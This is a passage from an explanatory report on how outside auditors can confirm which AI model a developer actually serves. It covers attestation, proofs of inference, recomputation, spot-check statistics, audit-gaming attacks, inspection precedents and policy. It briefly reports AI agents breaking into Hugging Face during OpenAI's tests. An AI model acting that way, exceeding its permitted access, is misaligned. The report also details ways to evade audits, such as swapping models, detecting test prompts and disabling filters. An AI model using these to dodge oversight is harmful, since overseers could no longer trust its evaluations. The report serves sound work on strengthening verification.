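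Comparing the enclave's answers with the public service's would help, but any secret prompt sent through an ordinary account is visible to Google and may have to be retired. AVERI could avoid most of this loss by adding a few hundred of AILuminate's public practice prompts to the enclave run and sending the same ones to the public service. If the model in the enclave were noticeably safer on these prompts, that would be a reason to investigate. Code that nobody has inspected could recognise public prompts and treat them differently, so it would be wise to send the public service some secret prompts as well, after the enclave run. In the invented probe, 100 requests were enough to tell the deployed checkpoint from its sibling.

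A more thorough remedy is to put customers' conversations in enclaves too. Under the third procedure in *Attestable Audits*, the enclave that serves a customer downloads the audit record, checks the model's hash before using the model, and stops if the hash is wrong. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score. A customer who gets a harmful answer can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The hash check would also catch the mistake if an engineer accidentally deployed the wrong version.

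Serving the public this way is becoming practical. In June 2026, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google had built a platform on Google Cloud for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple's devices. The platform is mainly meant to protect users' privacy, but similar technology could attest to an audited model.

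Even then, a developer could offer attested replies only to customers who ask for them. Auditors would ask and most other people would not, so the developer could again switch systems for audits. To prevent this, customers' software would have to automatically require attestation for every reply. The signed record would also have to cover more than the weights. In the invented probe, removing the safety filter leaves the deployed checkpoint's hash unchanged but quadruples the number of harmful answers.

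Attestation also cannot reveal a riskier model that the developer never loaded into an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of a chip maker's signature, have the same limit. A public log that automatically recorded every audit run could help with one form of selection, by showing readers whether a developer had submitted 27 variants and advertised the best.

### Larger models and deeper access

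Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models are much bigger, and Trask and colleagues expect audits of them to need clusters of protected machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such GPUs just to hold its parameters. *Attestable Audits* noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Clusters also create a new kind of leak, because the timing of traffic between GPUs may reveal something about the model even when the traffic is encrypted. The 2024 report listed this as an open research problem, and the Gemini team names large clusters with encrypted connections as its next milestone.

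The pilot gave evaluators only prompts and replies, but an enclave could also run an auditor's code on the model's activations. If that code recorded the activations inside the enclave along with a hash of the weights, the auditor would at least know which weights file produced them. That is hard to establish when the activations come from a developer's server. The developer would have to reveal enough of the model's structure for the auditor to write the code, and OpenMined has been working on ways for auditors to do so without seeing the full design.

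Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The reports on both OpenMined pilots cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5 per cent for the slowdown from GPU enclaves, though neither pilot was designed to test it. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, as they did in the rehearsal with GPT-2. If each release needs new negotiations, evaluators may not be able to repeat such an audit often enough to keep its findings current.

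## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation

In the Gemini pilot, the auditors could not check whether the model they tested was the one Google's customers use. A developer can show this by publishing a commitment to one model and later providing evidence, for randomly chosen replies, that this model produced them. The evidence could come from attested hardware, from a mathematical proof, which requires no trust in a chip maker, or from rerunning the request on a machine the auditor trusts. Proofs for large language models were far too slow to be practical until recently, and they still take dozens of times as much computation as generating the reply.

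### From commitment to spot check

A plain hash is enough to commit to the weights, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. An outsider could guess a short system prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matched, so the developer adds a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it.

Take the developer from the invented probe, whose deployed checkpoint gives harmful answers to 12 per cent of the requests and whose cautious sibling gives them to 2 per cent. An audit could run as follows:

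1. Before it sees any test, the developer publishes a commitment to the model in service and to everything else that shapes the answers, such as the safety filter, the system prompt and the sampling settings.
2. The auditor sends 1,000 new requests. The developer answers them with the committed model and supplies evidence that it did.
3. The developer logs every customer's request and reply, and publishes a hash of each day's log. Each customer gets a receipt for checking that the log includes their exchange.
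4. After the developer has published the hash, the auditor draws random numbers and uses them to pick s entries.
5. The developer proves that the committed model wrote those replies, or lets a trusted machine recompute them. An entry it cannot account for counts against it.

A dishonest developer can still commit to the sibling and get the favourable 2 per cent figure. But it then has to serve the sibling to its customers too, or almost every sampled reply will fail the check.

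If another model wrote a fraction f of the replies, the chance that the auditor catches at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

| Share of replies swapped | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An auditor needs about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching a swap that affects 1 per cent of replies, whether the log holds a million replies or a billion. A developer that gives a riskier version to one business customer might swap only 0.1 per cent of replies, and the auditor would then need about 3,000 checks. Sampling business accounts separately would reduce that number.

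### Keeping the host away from the sample

The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which replies the auditor will pick or remove any from the pool. A developer that knew the sample in advance could use the committed model for those replies alone, so the auditor draws the sample only after the log is fixed. The developer could also leave replies out of the log, but receipts guard against that if enough customers check them.

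If the sample were computed automatically from the hash of the log, no auditor would have to take part. But the developer could then change a meaningless entry to get a different sample, and repeat this until the sample missed the swap. With a 5 per cent chance of a miss each time, that would take 20 attempts on average.

*FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving replies from commercial services, is meant to withstand 2^64 attempts of this kind. It spot-checks pieces of the computation behind a single reply, in three groups. It needs 105 checks in each group to keep the chance of accepting a reply with half its computation wrong at 2^−40. If the developer had only one attempt, about 40 checks in each group would be enough.

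By default, that system accepts a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the committed rule. Its designer chose this limit to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. A provider that mixed two models to stay under the limit would have to keep both loaded, but could save up to half the cost. A host under audit, however, may want to change only the first few words of a reply, which can decide whether the model refuses. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the cost of proving by 6.6.

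### What a proof of inference proves

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is roughly that the developer holds weights that match the published commitment and produce a given reply when run on a given request. The checker sees the commitment, the request and the reply, but not the weights or the activations.

Running a model involves a long series of additions, multiplications and table look-ups. The prover records every intermediate value and commits to the record. It turns each step into an equation that the recorded values satisfy only if the step was correct. It then combines the equations using random numbers it could not choose, so that a single false step almost certainly makes the total wrong. The checker needs to verify only the total and a few entries in the record. In principle, the developer could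 also reveal the activations an auditor wants to study and prove that the committed weights produced them.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applied such proofs to whole evaluations, so that a developer could publish a private model's test score with evidence that the score is correct. ZkAudit, a protocol from the same year, also covered training. A developer using it commits to the training data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and answers an auditor's questions about either with a further proof. ZkAudit handled image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

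Proofs for language models took longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. A model normally makes one pass for each token it writes, so proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken more than 18 days. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues cut the proving time for the much smaller GPT-2 to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

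### FlashProve and Sable

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, records that Anthropic had publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would make a model's outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights". The company published a prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the system, which the company's staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions.

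FlashProve can prove replies from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, compared with 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens for the only earlier proof of that model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

A second system, described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), appeared the same month. It produces proofs for replies from Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters. The table combines figures from *Sable* with figures for FlashProve from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

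| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | about 110 | about 44 |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

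The two overhead multiples have different baselines. FlashProve measures its overhead against a fast commercial-style setup on eight GPUs, while Sable measures its overhead against its own serving software.

Proving every reply would take too much computing to be practical, but proving a small sample is feasible. For a service that writes a million replies a day, proving 300 of them at 72 times the usual computing would take as much as 21,600 extra replies, or about 2 per cent of the day's total. Sable would suit a closed model less well, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal closed weights. An auditor checking 300 replies a day would reach that number in under ten weeks.

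Anthropic has delivered the prototype it promised, though it calls the work "intermediate progress". The published tests used Meta's model, and a test on Anthropic's own model, Claude, would be harder to arrange. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all match.

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, lists limits of FlashProve that matter for an audit. By default, a proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check the random sampling of tokens, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete, shorter one.

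Checking one token per reply is weak evidence that the developer hasn't substituted a closely related model for the committed one. If the substitute were a more cautious version that chose the same token nine times in ten, only one swapped reply in ten would fail the check. If 1 per cent of replies were swapped, an auditor would then need about 3,000 checks instead of 300 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a swap.

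Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one a developer normally runs. Commercial services use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and a movable decimal point, but the provers use whole numbers because their equations must hold exactly. According to Solberg, this changes the most likely token at 7 to 9 per cent of positions in FlashProve and about 14 per cent in Sable. Two of the three models in Sable scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics tests, but that is weak evidence that they refuse the same requests. A developer could avoid this doubt by serving the whole-number version to its customers too.

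If the developer serves the original model but proves replies with a whole-number version, the two will sometimes disagree about a reply, and even an honest developer will have no proof to offer. Treating every missing proof as cheating would then lead an auditor to accuse honest developers, but excusing missing proofs would let a dishonest developer withhold them for replies it doesn't want checked. *FlashProve-Next* avoids the whole-number version to prevent this problem, and aims for an honest developer to be unable to prove fewer than one reply in a million. Its method is much less developed in other ways, and proving one reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

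### Running the request again

Recomputation takes far less computation than a proof, roughly as much as generating the original reply. However, the machine doing it needs the weights, the full request (including any hidden system prompt), and the seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices. A customer of a closed service has none of these. An auditor could have them on a machine it controls inside the developer's building, and could hash the weights there to confirm they match the commitment.

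Recomputation is difficult to use as a check because two honest runs can produce different results. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding a second 4. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together.

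These rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards then follows from a different text. Some models also send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that different GPUs produce different outputs from the same model, prompt and software, even when the model always picks its most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same problem with repeated requests to commercial services.

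An auditor can feed the recorded reply back into the model and check, at each position, whether the model could have chosen the recorded token. If the auditor knows the seed, there is usually only one plausible token and seldom more than three. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues rely on this in a proposal for catching thieves who smuggle weights out inside ordinary-looking replies, and they stress that the verifier must know the seed. The developer should not be free to choose the seed, because it could then try many and keep the one that makes a substitute model's reply look plausible. Sable derives the seed partly from a random number that the customer sends.

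*FlashProve-Next* sets its tolerances separately for each operation. It recomputes the operation from the inputs that the developer's software recorded, and accepts the recorded result if it falls within a rounding margin fixed in advance. Small errors cannot build up from layer to layer, because each check uses recorded inputs. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. But the developer publishes these margins as part of its commitment, so an auditor should measure them independently, as with the error rates in fairness audits.

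*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run but reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. A full proof with zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The newer method is faster because it assumes that a different model would produce visibly different values on the path. That assumption is weakest for a checkpoint closely related to the deployed one, which is also the most likely substitute in a self-hosted audit. The revealed values also expose some of the model's internals.

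### Passing the audit and failing in use

Even a flawless proof can certify a model that behaves badly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines protocols in which a developer commits to a model, proves that it meets a standard on the auditor's data, and later proves that each production reply came from the same model. The cryptography prevents the developer from substituting a different model after the audit, but the developer can still design the original model to pass the test.

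In one example, an insurer saves money by denying claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It sees the test cases before it commits to its training data. It adds them to that data with the correct answers, surrounds each one with near-copies labelled "deny", and trains a decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions. The tree gets every test case right and denies almost everything else. The insurer can truthfully prove that it trained the tree correctly on the data it committed to. In experiments, such a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh cases from the same population.

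If the auditor asks for a statistical test of whether the training data resemble the audit data, the insurer can also pass that by adding more copies of the test cases until the averages match. The attacks on accuracy and fairness worked even when the developer knew only a small fraction of the test cases.

Luck and colleagues question how people would use the earlier protocols, but do not dispute the mathematics. Auditors often take test cases from public benchmarks or reuse old ones, and companies commonly show their test data to the supplier they are auditing without making it finish its model first. Six of the nine published protocols that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, some because their designers suggested public test data without explaining how to keep a developer from preparing for it. Two of the three that were not vulnerable keep checking the model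 while it is in use.

The proposed fix is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues give a general protocol for this, and prove that a model that passes will also meet the standard on new cases from the same population, within a small margin of error. This requires a steady supply of new test data, because a developer that learns much of a test during one audit can prepare for it before the next.

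Code-to-data audits routinely break this condition because the host reads the auditor's code before running it. In the invented probe, the developer could adjust its filter to block all 1,000 requests without retraining the model, then commit to the adjusted filter and prove everything that followed. The developer therefore has to make the commitment before it reviews the code, and the auditor has to treat any later change as a new system.

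### What lies outside the commitment

A proof covers only the models the developer has committed to. *FlashProve-Next* excludes material produced by any other model, including separate classifiers. Many safety filters are separate classifiers. An auditor could therefore have a valid proof for every reply from the deployed checkpoint and still not know whether the filter, which stops three quarters of the checkpoint's harmful answers, was switched on.

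The developer could also run models it never committed to without invalidating its proofs. The hash of a log shows that nobody has altered the log since it was hashed, but not that the log includes every exchange. Customers can report missing entries, but nobody outside the developer would hold a receipt for a model that only its staff use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests. Accounting for a developer's total computing power, which the next section covers, could reveal a large undeclared model, but a small one might go unnoticed.

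A proof also cannot make up for a poor choice of tests. If an auditor sends the committed model 1,000 requests for help breaking into computers, a proof can establish that 120 of the answers were harmful. It provides no information about how the model responds to requests for help with a biological weapon, or what it does when it works for hours with software tools. To decide which of these to test, an auditor needs incident reports, internal logs and conversations with staff, and a proof does not require the developer to provide them.

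## Inspection practices and rules that limit the host's control

A developer that supplies valid proofs can still pick its own auditor, decide which records the auditor sees and bargain over what the auditor publishes. Rules and inspection practices can take some of these decisions away from the developer. The best evidence that such limits change behaviour comes from factories in western India.

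### Paying the auditor from a common fund

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

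The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial on 473 factories in two industrial regions. They assigned 233 of them at random to a new system, which changed four things:

- The research team chose each factory's auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
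- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the factories that were not paying them, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest firms.

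A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator reserved those penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for readings far over the limit.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who faced no repeat readings could take a bribe on top of the higher fee, and if factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. A law that adopts only one of the four changes, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result, may not have the same effect.

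The trial also tested whether auditors lied, not whether factories deceived them. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the day and switch them off afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars fully ran their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. Duflo and colleagues expected the new system to make this more common, if anything. A surprise repeat reading might expose this at a factory, because an engineer only needs to reach the chimney. Someone repeating an AI evaluation has to ask the developer to load the model again, which gives the developer notice of the test.

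The reform also did not get more factories to submit audits. In the first year, 70 per cent of factories under the new system submitted one, compared with 74 per cent under the old system, though some of those that did not submit had closed or turned out to be exempt. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms that year, while far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model. Choosing at random between two or three of them would give little protection from a developer that deals with all of them every year.

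The closest proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. This is slightly overstated, since METR has tested three Chinese open-weight models without any company's involvement, but it is nearly true of models whose weights are secret. However, a common fund would not give an evaluator such as METR access, which is what it most needs from developers.

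### Inspecting a host that has secrets

Nuclear inspectors are in much the same position as AI auditors, because the country they inspect has secrets to protect and may also have a reason to cheat. A statistical agency also has secrets to protect, but it has little reason to cheat.

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads. An inspector has to confirm that the object in each container is a warhead and not a dummy. The country won't open the containers, because warhead designs are among its most closely guarded secrets. It also owns the building, employs the guards and can prepare the objects in advance.

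Engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from the container, a sealed computer compares the readings with criteria that both sides have agreed, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The criteria might require the object to contain more than a set amount of plutonium, with a mix of isotopes typical of weapons. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later developed a barrier together, and in 2009 they rehearsed an inspection with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, playing the nuclear-armed host.

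Both sides have to trust this equipment. The host has to certify it, confirming that it cannot store or transmit the secret readings and is safe to use near explosives. The inspector has to authenticate it, confirming that the host has not rigged it to show green for a dummy warhead. Whichever side last had the equipment to itself could have altered it. The host usually insists on having it last, because it will stand next to a warhead, and will not let the inspector take it home after a measurement.

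Random selection makes it much harder for the host to rig the measuring equipment. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices. The inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle, which reveals no secrets because those nine have never been near a warhead. If the host has rigged one device, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector uses it for the measurement. Otherwise, a careful inspector will find the tampering when dismantling it. If the host has rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine that the inspector dismantles.

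The inspector also needs a genuine warhead as a trusted reference for comparison. One suggestion is to take it from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, because a country that relies on its deterrent is unlikely to have mounted fakes. The same reasoning supports testing an AI model through an ordinary customer's account.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make that comparison without recording anything secret. In a simplified version, a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a detector, but only the host knows that number. The two sides agree on a total of 1,000, and the host secretly loads the detector with 700 counts beforehand. If the object matches, the detector reads 1,000 after the measurement, and the inspector learns only that it matched. If a dummy would add 250 counts, the host could load 750 for it. But after the loading, the inspector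 randomly chooses which detector to use for the reference warhead and which for the object under test. Half the time the dummy is measured with the detector meant for the genuine warhead, and the totals are 950 and 1,050. A host that tried this in ten rounds would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing all of them.

The analogy with AI fails because software is easy to copy. A warhead is a heavy object made of material that few countries can produce. An inspector can tag it, seal its container and count it again next year. A developer can copy a model's weights, change the copy, run it for an audit and delete it, and the only trace may be in the developer's own logs.

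A warhead inspector also needs only a yes-or-no answer, while an AI auditor usually has open questions. An information barrier might help confirm that the audited model is the one in production. A device that both sides had checked could hash the weights on the audit machine and on a production server, and show only whether they match. The barrier would not help with the rest of the audit. The nuclear precedent also consists of prototypes and rehearsals, since no treaty has yet put an information barrier into routine use. It therefore offers good designs but no track record of detecting cheating.

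### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues drew on arms control when they proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. They want each audit to state its level, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. In the table, each level includes the access that the levels below it provide.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
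| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. API access to several versions, reasoning traces, the ability to switch safety filters off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews with staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable results; practice that departs from policy | Long-running concealment; hidden training runs |
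| AAL-3, high | Years. White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything of concern | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden runs and selective disclosure | New methods of evasion; hardware that someone tampered with before delivery |

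The levels permit very different conclusions. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report finding no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, based on three weeks of API access. An AAL-3 auditor could say that computing records rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors check that the model they are testing is the one in use, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Their check should therefore catch an engineer who connected them to a test build by mistake. It might not catch the developer in the invented probe, which deliberately runs a more cautious variant of its deployed checkpoint, because someone at the company could show the auditors a matching hash for the wrong server. Protection against deliberate substitution starts at AAL-3, and auditors work on the assumption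 that the company is deceiving them only at AAL-4.

### Looking for what the developer left out

For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to find evidence that a company has withheld information. The most ambitious is compute accounting, tracking a company's computing power closely enough to tell whether its declared work explains all of it. An inspector can physically count the chips that run models, even though the models themselves are easy to copy.

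A developer with 100,000 GPUs has 72 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared training, research and customer service add up to 66 million, the auditor asks about the other 6 million, which might be idle time and repairs or an undeclared large model. This method works much less well for small models. Training a deployed checkpoint further to produce a more cautious version could use only a few thousand GPU-hours, which would be lost when the totals are rounded. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing use on trust.

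The auditor can also draw logs at random, along with the records of which model the developer derived from which. This keeps the developer from choosing the examples, which OpenAI did at first for the Hugging Face inquiry. As a third check, the auditor can compare what the developer publishes with what it writes internally.

Brundage and colleagues cite two financial auditing standards as precedent for drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Those standards are somewhat milder, since an auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, which warns readers without assuming that the missing evidence is unfavorable. Either response would improve on letting a company withdraw without readers knowing. Since a developer may have a sound security reason to refuse, the proposal includes arbitration by an outside body.

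The remaining safeguard is employees who report what the company hides. The proposal calls for protected channels between employees and the auditor, and for bounties for such disclosures. Under AAL-4, employees would be paid for reporting unaccounted computing power. Past experience supports this idea, since internal documents exposed Meta's cleaning of its ad library when searches could not. But employees have to trust the protection, and OpenAI's recent dismissals may have made that harder.

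### Have the dates held?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They thought AAL-2 could be achieved in early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon.

AAL-2 has been only partly achieved. METR's risk report of early 2026 had much of the breadth that this level requires, but METR had to rely on each company to say which model it had supplied. By mid-2026, none of the outside evaluations described earlier had independently confirmed which model was being tested.

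Technology is no longer the main obstacle to that step. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that, at a workshop in May, proving which version of a model is running appeared tractable with current methods. It also appeared commercially useful, because it would alert a developer to tampering by its own staff. Anthropic's prototype for such proofs followed in November.

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 look too early. AAL-3 requires cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models, and the workshop treated evidence about training as a direction for future research. Its report also warned that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models and offer limited protection against a sophisticated physical attack. Researchers at the workshop were working on sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption from outside the computers. The readings give only a coarse picture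 of what the chips are doing, but they reveal little about the model and the developer's software cannot alter them. The sensors could eventually provide an independent source of data for compute accounting, which currently lacks one.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act leaves most testing to the developer. A company must evaluate its general-purpose model and document the results if the model poses a systemic risk, but the Act does not require it to hire an outside auditor. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per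 cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these powers.

The regulator therefore chooses the evaluator and can specify which model to evaluate. The developer may well still host the evaluation, and the Act itself does not set out how the Commission should confirm that the API serves the model customers use.

A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes further on outside testing. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That would help with selective exposure, because a developer could no longer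 offer only the filtered product. The code also restricts training on the evaluators' questions and protects evaluators from retaliation for publishing if they follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. But the company still selects the evaluators and tells them which version is which.

The Digital Services Act takes more control away from the host. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but not AI models as such. A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator instead of the platform, and the regulator vets the researcher and decides whether the request is justified. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not hold the data, or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers must commit to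 publishing their results free of charge.

Detailed rules in force since October 2025 let the regulator specify a secure environment for the analysis, so the data can stay protected while someone other than the host settles disputes. The rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. An overview might have helped the academics in the Meta election study, who could request only data they knew existed.

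The same Act is less strict about audits. Each large platform must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not serve for more than ten consecutive years or have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. These conditions are sensible, but they resemble the safeguards Gujarat had on paper while 29 per cent of its audits were false. Nobody chooses the platform's auditor at random or routinely repeats a sample of its work.

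Evaluators have also begun to set conditions for themselves. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, emphasises the evaluator's independence and rules out payment that depends on the findings. They consider the payment rule necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. An evaluator can cite the standard when turning down a bad contract but cannot use it to force a developer to offer better terms.

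### American proposals at the end of 2026

No US federal law requires an outside audit of a frontier model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California applies the law will have effects well beyond the state.

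On 3 December the White House published dates for a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place a month later, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Six developers hiring auditors at once would be a considerable change, but each would be hiring its own auditor, as companies in Gujarat did before the trial. In a coalition letter in September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The signatories wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

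Three bills would make outside evaluation part of federal law, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing:

| Proposal | Who tests | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Government safety standards; tests before internal as well as public use |
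| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change the host's position most. The developer would still run the machines, but an evaluator working on site could learn which checkpoints exist, talk to the engineers who deploy them and notice when the model under test is not the one that staff use. Testing before internal use would also cover models that customers cannot use. The bill has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) shows that in November they were still asking experts for comments. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would not take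 effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

A government evaluator may not be neutral. The Commerce Department has a small division for testing new AI systems, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Trust Regulation is meant to shield American statistical agencies from the politics of their departments. An AI evaluator with the power to delay a product would need at least as much protection, from both the White House and the companies.

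Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which shows what one developer would accept. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each company periodically. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises Politico's account. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of the gravest kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, which would stop the company from hiding those findings. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the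 FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

### Developers' objections

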